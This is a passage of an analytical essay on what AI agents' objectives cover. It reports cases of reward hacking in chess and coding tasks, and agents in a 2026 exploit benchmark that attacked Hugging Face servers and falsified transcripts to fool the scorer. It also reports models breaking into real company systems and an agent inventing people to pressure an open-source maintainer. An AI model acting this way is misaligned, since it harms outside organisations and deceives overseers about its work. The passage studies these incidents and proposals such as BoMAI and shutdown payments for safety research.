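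Language-model agents already represent computers and graders, so Cohen's reason for expecting a chess program to ignore the computer that scores it does not apply to them. Broersen's argument about search spaces does not apply either, because nobody has limited a language model's options to chess moves, even when its task is a game of chess. These agents also have the kind of world model that Omohundro's chess robot needed, one that includes people and plugs.

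### Three explanations of an unwanted action

Suppose an agent has to break into a test machine and retrieve a piece of text called a flag, and on the way it breaks into a company's real server. Three possible explanations predict different behaviour in some situations. In the score explanation, the agent's objective covers the score, so it will accept a recorded pass however it comes about. In the task explanation, the objective covers only the task, and the company's server was a means of getting the flag. In the simulation explanation, the agent mistook the server for part of a simulated exercise.

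| Situation | Score explanation | Task explanation | Simulation explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible, but the agent can fake a pass | Fakes the pass | Gains nothing by faking it | No prediction |
| The agent learns that the server is real | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| The agent learns that nobody will score the run | Has no reason to continue | Continues | No prediction |

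The score and task explanations, as the table states them, assume an objective that gives no weight to harming outsiders. The simulation explanation assumes the opposite. If an agent gains G by continuing, gives a probability p to the target being real, and counts damage to a real target as a loss of C, it continues when

G > p × C.

With G = 1 and C = 10, the agent stops once p exceeds 10%, but with C = 0 it never stops. A mistaken belief can therefore explain an agent's conduct only if the agent would have acted differently without it. That requires an objective, or at least a learned rule, that treats real damage differently from simulated damage. An agent whose objective covered nothing outside the exercise would continue even if it knew the damage was real.

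### Altered chess games and exploited scoring code

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, published a chess experiment. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), the researchers gave language models a losing position against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. In a substantial fraction of trials, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 edited the game state or other files instead of losing. These three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed.

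The hint presumably gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet no new access, but it may have changed which options they considered. A model that plays legal moves until it gets a hint may therefore have the same objective as one that edits the board unprompted.

These edits resemble overwriting the result file in the invented chess example, except that the stored board determines how the rest of the game goes, so a program that changes it may go on to win the game the computer is running. The edit therefore serves an objective that covers the outcome of that game as much as one that covers recorded wins. Only an objective restricted to games played by the rules excludes it. The experiment is good evidence that no such restriction governed the models' choices, but it can't distinguish the score explanation from a loose reading of the task. The simulation explanation adds little, because the game was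 a test and no outsider stood to lose anything.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* also points out that Palisade's design puts honesty in conflict with reaching the goal. A model's behavior in a lost position is weak evidence of how often it would touch the files in a game it could win.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found comparable behaviour in software development and AI research tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. Researchers call this reward hacking, a broader term than reward tampering because it includes exploiting a faulty scoring rule without changing it. The tasks' designers had tested them on people and other agents beforehand to make the instructions clear and cheating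 difficult. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted, since they showed awareness that their behaviour went against those wishes and disavowed cheating when asked.

An impossibly high score does not help someone who wanted a faster program, so these cases fit the score explanation better than the task explanation. A learned habit would also explain them, and is simpler than an objective. If exploiting tests earned reward during training, the learning rule would have strengthened that habit whether or not the model compares plans by their expected scores. The models' disavowals of cheating do not settle the matter, because training can shape how a model answers questions about cheating separately from how it works on a task.

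Clearer instructions don't always reduce reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), which cites METR's findings, lists rates of reward hacking under different prompts. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. This doesn't show that the request made things worse, since with 20 runs for each prompt, for example, the difference would be only three runs. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models cheated because nobody had told them not to.

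### What the Hugging Face agents were looking for

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported in August that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved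 were instances of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into its target. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check each agent's transcript, the record of what it did, and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag by breaking into the target. OpenAI's set-up had no such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag.

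Suppose an agent is mistakenly 95% sure that the check exists. It would then expect a 5% chance of passing if it handed in the flag and, say, a 20% chance if it tried to fake a legitimate solution, so faking one would look better. An agent with the same objective and a correct belief would hand in the flag, pass, and have no reason to attack anyone. The agents' actions thus depended on an error in their world model as well as on their objective.

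METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. Earlier press coverage had emphasised the answers. Fortune (2026), for example, described agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass. METR used AI tools to classify the reasons for joining that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents, all of which joined during the attack's busiest hour for new participants, and many of these agents had several reasons.

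| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

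About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and considered the two reasons often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's record to learn how the scorer had treated it.

The score explanation fits most of this evidence. An agent whose objective covers a genuine break-in gains nothing by forging one, even if the specified weakness can't yield the flag. Yet at least 20% of the agents METR examined expressed interest in altering their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the ones METR found were small tests. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts always considered how to fool the automated scorer, never people.

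Some earlier events fit the task explanation better. In the first hours, most messages were about finding valid solutions, but attempts to fool the scorer took over by 10 July. In May, OpenAI had unintentionally given agents in other training runs tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One agent left a note asking any other agent that found the missing file to upload it. Another looked for the file on Hugging Face. These agents needed the file to do their assigned work, so they may have gone outside the task only to complete it.

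Neither explanation accounts for agents that gave up their own chances. Several of the group's projects relied on volunteers who risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for this purpose after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chance of success might already be close to zero. Another abandoned a similar experiment minutes before submitting its work because it estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10%. An objective covering only the agent's own score explains the second decision much better than the first. An objective covering every agent's score would explain both only with some adjustment. A researcher also told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents, so the volunteers may have learned a habit of helping.

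The simulation explanation fits the attack poorly. METR examined samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described what they were doing as unintended. It saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it would mean manipulating a real person. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. References to real researchers and real breaches also make it unlikely that the agents thought the target was simulated, though an agent could believe that and still consider the target out of scope.

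The evidence for all these motives is mostly text that the agents wrote while working. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had given a misleading picture. METR also had no access to the research model, so it couldn't test whether changing a detail of the task changed the behaviour. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stressed the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

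OpenAI's descriptions of the incident show how easily the explanations can be confused. Its technical report called the actions a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluations, while the accompanying summary called them misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true if solving an evaluation means getting a pass and the task's goal is a genuine break-in.

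### Real systems and simulated ones

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. These runs affected three organisations, one of them in four runs. Six runs is about one in 23,500, but many of the others may never have led the model to a real target, so this rate is weak evidence of what a model does when it finds one.

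Each model had to find a flag in a fictional scenario. The prompt told it that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the environments, the internet was in fact available. Anthropic argued that the models had reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise, since cybersecurity tests often include realistic details. The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

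- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it did not stop on that account. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and never revisited the question.
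- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it worked out that the application had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

The simulation explanation fits the research model best. The model acted while it believed the targets were simulated and stopped when it no longer believed this, as an agent with a large enough C would. It revised its belief without help, but only after it had compromised the application.

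A false belief, which the prompt had encouraged, also only partly explains what Mythos 5 did. The model met strong evidence against the belief, including a long series of obstacles to registering an account, which Anthropic thought would have tipped off a human participant. If training rewarded completed tasks, it may also have rewarded reasoning that favoured carrying on, including beliefs that allowed the model to finish. In that case, the belief and the objective are not separate explanations. The published account doesn't show whether training had this effect. Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed.

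Opus 4.7's behaviour is the hardest to excuse. In its general analysis, Anthropic says the model persisted because it assumed that attacking the real company was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's account of the incident reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model recognised a real system and carried on, as the score and task explanations predict. Nothing Anthropic reported distinguishes between those two explanations. The models pursued the assigned flag and, as far as the account shows, did not try to deceive the scorer, but retrieving the flag would have satisfied an objective about the task and an objective about the score equally well.

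In tests that AISI ran the same month, the agents had internet access by design. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI reported no such actions in the other five models' 44 runs.

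Most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. Later agents also found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so those percentages shouldn't be treated as rates for independent trials. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

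AISI thought the agent did these things to complete its assigned task. This task explanation fits well, because persuading the maintainer was useful only as a step towards the simulated network. AISI considered the evidence mixed on whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world. Some of the most striking behaviour doesn't help settle that question. For example, when somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It would have had the same reason to do so if it had thought the maintainer was a scripted character, because it would still have needed the character's approval.

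In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations that gave it no access to real organisations. It found that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or services that a target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These tests allow a better comparison than the July incidents because AISI designed them to measure this behaviour. But models sometimes recognise that they are in a simulation, and if the agent may have done so, a simulated attack cannot show how it weighs real harm.

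In tests of realistic browsing and office settings, however, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be more careful with someone's files and also more inclined to leave the permitted area in a hacking exercise, where its task is to attack systems. A single number for how well a model stays within its task would not show that difference. In a September revision of Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

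### Instructions and configuration

All of these incidents happened in tests or training runs, and nearly all had a faulty set-up. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks. Anthropic told its agents in their prompts that there was no internet access. Errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted area. These facts support a fourth reading, that poor instructions and configuration explain the behaviour without any claim about what the agents' objectives cover.

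This reading predicts where trouble occurs and points directly to repairs. Anthropic thought its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI noted that AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but never explained what the agents could use the internet for. AISI accepted that this may have contributed. The security writer Bruce Schneier has called such conduct "genie behavior", a label he repeats in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The comparison fits this reading because a genie in a story may grant a wish exactly as worded and do a lot of damage without any aims of its own.

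In the largest case, ExploitGym, the agents' prompt clearly limited them to the specified weakness, with a warning that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length, then put enormous effort into getting round it. AISI also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently in the same set-up, so configuration cannot explain the differences between them. Those differences must come from the models or from chance, and chance could explain some of the gap because one agent accounted for so much of the activity.

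The fourth reading also does not explain why a faulty set-up led to these particular actions. An agent with an impossible task could have reported that it was impossible. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to the hacking or cheating, and none in which it tried. One agent noted that it had no user to notify.

Impossible tasks separate an objective about solving the task from an objective about getting a pass. When an agent can solve its task, both objectives lead to the same action because solving the task earns a pass, so training on solvable tasks can't distinguish them. A task with no solution plays the same role as the recycling robot's broken gauge. The faulty configuration in July 2026 exposed a difference that already existed.

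It is less clear how the agents came to behave this way. METR has called on AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder, but its own inquiry at OpenAI did not cover training. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model behind most of the attack had trained during a period when agents had an unintended message board and an unintended route to the internet. If using either ever helped an agent earn reward, training would have strengthened the habit, just as selection favoured distant moves in the tic-tac-toe tournament. An agent with that habit might look for other agents and outside resources whenever it got stuck, whatever its objective covered.

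## Objectives designed to cover only an abstract or closed world

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got their objectives from training, and nobody had specified what those objectives covered. Some researchers have proposed specifying the coverage from the start, with an objective that assigns value only to events in a chosen world, such as a simulation, a mathematical structure or a sealed room. An agent with such an objective would gain nothing by acting on anything else. A conventional chess engine already works this way because it models only chess. The proposals are for more capable agents, which could work out that they run on a computer and that people can interfere with it.

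### A payment for shutting down

Stuart Armstrong, whose work Krueger considered underappreciated, proposed an agent that acts in a virtual world and shuts itself down if it concludes that people can affect that world from outside. The virtual world W is deterministic, proceeds in turns and includes the agent. A second world, W′, is the same except that random influences from outside are possible, which is how human interference would look to the agent. On each turn the agent earns an ordinary reward between a minimum a and 1. Shutting down pays R′ in W′ and nothing in W. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so an agent that shuts down on turn T earns a total of

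γ^T · I · R′ + Σ γ^t · r_t,

where I is 1 in W′ and 0 in W, r_t is the ordinary reward on turn t, and the sum runs over the turns before T.

Armstrong's theorem uses the function f(p) = (1 − p)/p, which gives the odds against W′ when the agent assigns it probability p. Take two probabilities, q and a larger p. If

f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γ,

then designers can choose a and R′ so that the agent always shuts down when its probability for W′ is above p, and never does while that probability is below q. Between q and p, the theorem guarantees nothing.

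The proof compares shutting down now with the best and worst cases of carrying on. Shutting down now is worth p · R′. In the best case of carrying on, the agent learns on the next turn which world it is in. It then either shuts down for γR′ or earns 1 per turn forever, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Shutting down beats even this if R′ > f(p)/(1 − γ)². In the worst case, the agent at probability q learns nothing and earns only *a* per turn. Carrying on still beats shutting down if R′ < f(q) · *a*/(1 − γ).

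With γ = 0.9, q = 0.1, p = 0.6 and a = 0.9, f(p) is about 0.67 and f(q) is 9. Their ratio is about 0.074, which is below 0.1, so the condition holds. R′ must then lie between about 66.7 and 81. If the designers choose 80, shutting down at a probability of 60% is worth 48 and carrying on is worth at most 47.2. At 10%, shutting down is worth 8 and carrying on is worth at least 8.1. These bounds ignore the ordinary reward that the agent earns in W′, which Armstrong's formula includes. Counting it moves the range to between about 76.7 and 90 but doesn't change the theorem's condition, and R′ = 80 works either way.

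The gap between the two thresholds depends on how patient the agent is. If q stays at 10%, p must be above 53% for γ = 0.9 and above 92% for γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for agents that care about the distant future, which also have the most reason to resist interference. Armstrong also proved a version in which the probability must stay above p, or below q, for n turns in a row. With γ = 0.9 and n = 10, p can be as low as 15%.

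The theorem concerns the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong. If people are interfering but the agent assigns this a probability of only 5%, it continues, and nothing in the reward function corrects the mistake. Claude Mythos 5 showed how this can happen when it decided it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. An agent that wrongly believes in outside influence shuts down unnecessarily, which is inconvenient but safe.

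The payment also gives the agent a reason to investigate. At a probability of 5%, an agent that earns 1 per turn and never learns more expects a total of 10. If it could find out for certain by the next turn, its expected total would rise to about 13, because it would have a 5% chance of collecting the payment. It might find out by provoking the people outside and seeing whether anything changes. An agent with no interest in the outside world would not do this, so the objective creates some of the attention to outsiders it was meant to make unnecessary.

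A small change in the definition of W′ makes this worse. Armstrong defines W′ as a world where outside influence is possible, and the agent cannot change whether it is possible. If the reward instead depends on whether influence has occurred, an agent that can cause influence has a strong reason to do so. It could spend up to 19 turns getting no reward while it gets someone to interfere, then shut down, and still do better than by getting 1 per turn forever.

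*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal. People place barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the agent has completed a task. This has the advantage that being shut down is easier to define than most human goals. But whether the agent has been shut down is a fact about a physical machine, so the objective's domain is not closed. The agent therefore has a reason to look for ways past the barriers without doing the task.

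Specifying Armstrong's reward function doesn't give a trained network the corresponding goal. Suppose engineers train a network in a virtual world, interfere in some episodes and reward it for shutting down in those. The network could learn to shut down when outside influence is probable, or only when it sees the kinds of interference the engineers used. If its behaviour affected how often they interfered, training would also strengthen whatever behaviour caused the interference.

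### An agent that models its own machine

*Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, a reworked version of the idea, observes that sealed boxes and boundaries between agent and environment are only approximately real. A model is exactly true only inside itself, so the agent runs in a virtual machine and has a complete model of that machine, including its own program. It considers two hypotheses: that the model is correct, and that random bits sometimes flip. From outside the machine, a flipped bit means the real world has disturbed the computation.

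The agent has a utility function between 0 and 1 over the virtual world, and a button that ends the simulation. Pressing the button counts as 2 if bits sometimes flip, and as whatever utility the agent has achieved if they don't. A discount factor r close to 1 reduces both values over time, so the agent has a reason to finish its task promptly and press the button. Suppose r is 0.99 and the agent expects to reach a utility of 0.9 in ten steps, but would get 0 by stopping now. It presses the button immediately only if it thinks the probability that bits sometimes flip is above about 81%. According to the post, the formula probably needs improvement.

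Including the agent in the model can reveal outside influence that a model of the board alone would miss. In the AlphaZero memory example, the search improves because the operating system has ended other programs, but the board doesn't change. An agent that models its own machine would predict how deeply it can search. If it noticed that it was searching deeper than the rules of its virtual machine allow, that would be evidence of outside influence and a reason to switch off.

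The post also describes a failed version that was meant to let the agent know about the real world but ignore it. The agent was asked for the best action that a certain machine, A, could compute. It would know that it was A and that modifying itself would break this connection, so it would not modify itself. But the same reasoning would give it a motive to stop anyone else from modifying it. The objective referred to A only to limit the agent's reasoning, but A is a physical object, so protecting it is a goal in the real world.

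### A computation that people only watch

Alex Mennen proposed leaving the outside world out of the objective. In his proposal, the agent and the toy world it acts on are both abstract computations, and a computer only lets people see what happens in them. Tampering with the computer would not change those computations, just as making a calculator display 57 for 7 × 8 would not change the product from 56.

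An agent of this kind might be able to manipulate the people who run the simulation into giving it a faster computer, and it could then change what their computer shows. But the abstract toy world contains no such people and no faster computer, so the manipulation would achieve nothing there. If its objective covers only the abstract world, the agent has no reason to try.

A commenter on the proposal doubted that more computing power would be useless, since the agent could use it to think for longer without altering the toy world and would probably do better. Whether extra computing power helps depends on what the designers hold fixed. Suppose a chess program wins 60% of its games when it examines a million positions per move and would win 80% if it examined ten million. Extra computing power helps if the program's objective covers any game that its moves produce on an abstract board. It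 doesn't help if the objective covers only the games of the program that examines exactly a million positions, because a program that examines more is a different program, and the original's record stays at 60%. Mennen's proposal needs the second kind of objective, which fixes the program as well as the board.

The commenter expected it to be very hard to make an agent want the result of running itself without modification. Mennen replied that the abstract agent runs on idealised hardware inside the toy world and would discard any plan to influence spectators as a waste of computation, so an accurate simulation of it would do the same. The commenter called this picture fatalistic and doubted that it fits an agent with preferences, though it seemed clearer after a fuller explanation. Mennen's reply is sound as long as the simulation is accurate, but it does not explain how to find a program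 that is such an agent.

Another commenter expected the isolation to leak in practice. Quantum cryptography is perfectly secure in theory, but early devices sent several particles where the theory assumed one, which let an eavesdropper intercept some of them. Mennen was not concerned about information leaving the toy world, which happens whenever anyone looks at the result, because the agent has no incentive to exploit it. He considered leaks into the computation more serious because they make it differ from the abstract one. He suggested that error detection and correction could make these leaks very rare, although he said he was not an expert.

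This answer deals with effects that an agent plans, but not with those found through selection. The evolved radio partly prompted Mennen's proposal, since tests in a computer model would have excluded the laboratory's radio waves. But selection inside a simulator can still favour programs that exploit the simulator's errors, as Sims's swimming creatures did.

Training a network in a toy world also doesn't guarantee that its objective will be about the abstract toy world. The network could equally learn to pursue the successes that the computer records, which match successes in the abstract world as long as the computer works correctly.

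### Whether solutions from a closed world are useful

Even if such an agent worked as intended, people would have to apply its solutions in the real world. The commenter who asked about computing power doubted that anyone could build a virtual world similar enough to the real one for this to work. Designers rely on many common-sense constraints that they cannot easily put into words. A simulated world would leave these out, so the agent would ignore them. Mennen accepted that this could limit the method, but thought that many engineering tasks require no more explicit knowledge of physics than people already have.

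*Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* suggests a modest use that avoids much of the difficulty. Researchers could give the agent a library of possible drugs and a description of a site on a protein, and ask which drugs would bind there. If they tested its top 1,000 suggestions, they would probably find one that works or discover that their model of molecules is badly wrong. The agent would also find solutions that exploit errors in the model, which the researchers could then correct. They could examine these solutions fairly safely, because an agent whose objective covers only the model would not design them to exploit the people reading them.

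Restricting an objective to a model removes the agent's reason to act on the world, but it does not make the agent's advice safe to follow. A richer model makes the solutions both more useful and more dangerous. In one of the post's examples, researchers ask an agent with a detailed model of biology and epidemics to cure the flu. It designs a virus that makes people almost immune, and the researchers release the virus after tests confirm this effect. A few years later the virus kills everyone, which also eliminates the flu. The agent's objective did not cover real people, but the researchers carried out its plan in the real world.

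### Producing an answer and storing one

A related distinction applies to systems that only answer questions. Suppose the correct answer is A. One system's goal could be to output A in isolation from any particular world. Another system's goal could be to ensure that A ends up in the memory of the physical computer the system runs on. If both systems can easily work out A, they give the same answer.

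The two goals differ when A is hard to find. A system might have a 30% chance of factorising a large number on its own computer and a 90% chance if it takes over a thousand others. The physical goal gives it a reason to take them over, but the isolated goal doesn't, because what the system would output on its own hardware is the same whatever happens to the other machines. Even after finding A, a system with the physical goal might protect the computer to stop anyone overwriting the answer, much as Ring and Orseau's agent protects its program.

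A goal is isolated if the system can affect how well the goal is met only by choosing what to output. Such a goal can still be about real things. For example, the goal could be to output the word that most often followed a given text in human writing before the system existed. The correct word depends on physical facts, but the system cannot change them because they are in the past.

The two goals are hard to distinguish in training because a training program has to read an answer from memory before scoring it. Hard questions would separate the goals only if the system could get help from outside, and then pursuing the physical goal would earn more reward.

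### A boxed agent that cares about one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that operates in a sealed room with a human operator and does not require a virtual world. At each step the agent displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator asks to leave, the agent gets 0 for every remaining step, and the episode ends before the door opens. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward.

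Power outside the room is useless to BoMAI because its objective, by design, covers only the current episode. It might persuade the operator to do something after leaving the room, but by then it would already have received all of the episode's reward. BoMAI is therefore an exception to Omohundro's argument that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power, though it may still seek power inside the room, for instance over the operator.

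This reasoning assumes that the agent believes it. Cohen and colleagues point out that the rewards are stored in a computer's memory, which something could alter later. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is the stored number, not the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that would change the stored number after the door opened. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience cannot show which number is its reward, as in Cohen's later example of the box and the camera.

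BoMAI's design resolves this through the agent's starting beliefs. Each of its world models is a program that takes in actions and produces observations and rewards. The program has only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes, when it cannot produce output. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens can do all its calculations about that world between episodes. A model in which the reward depends on what the operator does after leaving must calculate those actions during the episode, using the limited memory.

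The designers multiply each model's initial probability by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs, so models that need more memory start with less weight. If β is 0.5 and one model needs 20 more cells than another, it starts about a million times less probable, other things being equal. This ratio stays the same as long as both models predict the data equally well. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also counts the program's internal states as memory, because doubling their number has the same effect as adding a cell.

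A severe penalty also slows learning. Suppose β is 0.1 and the true model needs 100 more cells than a crude one. The true model then starts out 10^100 times less probable than the crude one. If each episode's data raise its relative probability tenfold, the two models become equally probable after 100 episodes.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if its reward corresponds to something in the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. An agent that plans with a benign model has no incentive to affect the outside world. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

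The proof first shows that, after enough episodes, the model BoMAI considers most probable predicts the results of BoMAI's behaviour almost perfectly. If β is small enough, that model also very probably uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. By assumption, any model that is this accurate but not benign would need more memory, so a model that meets both conditions must be benign.

This argument depends on several assumptions:

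- The true environment is among the models that BoMAI considers. This forces it to consider an enormous number, including some that simulate the whole world, so no computer could run it.
- Accurate models that are not benign need more memory than the truth. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.
- No information leaves the room during an episode.

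The evidence for the second assumption is slight. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard and, for each, took the smallest neural network among the agents that performed better than the median. Larger tasks tended to need wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum described by three numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. But these are different tasks, whereas the assumption is about how a model of a room compares with a model of the same room plus the outside world. The researchers said the data did not settle the matter.

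A second theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes. BoMAI calls on the mentor when it expects to learn a lot, and does so less and less often. In the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said he had also considered letting the agent explore on its own, but rejected the idea because a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether that led to high reward.

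The safety theorem does not establish when BoMAI becomes benign or what it might do before then. One commenter argued that results of this kind are easier to prove than they seem. Whenever a bad model leads the agent to tamper with its memory, the model makes a prediction that the good model doesn't, and it loses credibility if the prediction fails. Such failures can happen only finitely many times, so the tampering eventually stops even without a memory penalty, but one successful attempt could be disastrous. Cohen answered that his proof, which then concerned an earlier version of the design, did not rely on the agent trying dangerous actions and failing. He suspected that BoMAI would be safe throughout its lifetime, but had shown this only in the limit.

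### What happens inside the room

An objective limited to the room still covers the operator, so BoMAI gains by giving answers that seem convincing, whether or not they are correct. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, another commenter, imagined someone asking BoMAI whether their symptoms require emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital ends the episode and the agent gets 0 reward for the remaining steps. A better box would not prevent this reward hacking, because it happens within the intended boundary.

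Dai also worried that BoMAI might win high rewards by converting the operator to a persuasive but harmful world view, which the operator could then spread. Cohen replied that the agent would have no reason to make the ideas spread, and that effects nobody is optimising for are less likely to be catastrophic. That is a fair reason to expect less danger than from an agent that seeks power, but it is less reassuring when ideas win rewards because people find them convincing, since that also helps them spread.

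The assumption about information can also fail. In a comment under *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*, Krueger included boxes that leak no information in his list of important leaky abstractions, with BoMAI as his example. The effect of a leak depends on whether it runs in both directions. If information only gets out, the agent may affect the world by accident but cannot raise its reward that way. If the agent can send something out and receive a benefit before the episode ends, the true model of its situation is no longer benign, so the theorem's assumption fails. Better predictions could then lead the agent towards the leak instead of away from it.

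The memory penalty may still give some protection. A model that omits an unused leak could predict everything the agent has seen while needing less memory, so BoMAI would tend to select it. That protection would end once the agent's or mentor's actions revealed the leak. Another commenter asked whether an agent's belief that its box works might be enough. The belief would remove the agent's incentive to act outside the box, but telling Anthropic's models that they had no internet access did not stop them from accessing real systems.

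### BoMAI as a trained network

BoMAI is a mathematical definition of an agent, and its objective is part of that definition. Its designers hope its features will carry over to systems people can build. The short horizon is the easiest feature to imitate, since engineers can train a network on the reward from one episode at a time. But a network trained this way can still acquire longer-term goals, as the office agent that resets every hour illustrates.

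The preference for models that use little memory is harder to transfer to neural networks, which have their own inductive biases. Limiting a network's size would not necessarily make it ignore the stored reward. The Space Requirements Assumption is also less plausible for a language model, because it already represents computers and graders and might need very little extra memory to represent a change to a stored reward.

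Learned world models could also contain parts that pursue goals of their own. Cohen considered this the most likely way for a practical approximation of BoMAI to become unsafe. A commenter asked whether training a predictive model would make the problem much easier if it proves hard to train a policy to have the right goals. The commenter thought it probably would not. Cohen tentatively answered that unwanted goals are about equally likely in a model that predicts the world and in one that imitates a person, since both learn by prediction.

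## Behavioural tests of what an objective covers

BoMAI's definition includes its objective, so people can tell what the objective covers without running the agent. A trained network has no such definition, but its behaviour can provide some evidence. Ordinary behaviour rarely helps, because objectives with different domains usually lead to the same actions. A tester therefore lists the candidate domains, builds a situation in which objectives with those domains would lead to different actions, and watches which action the system takes. A good test produces a result that is much more likely under one candidate objective than under another.

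### Separating the three chess objectives

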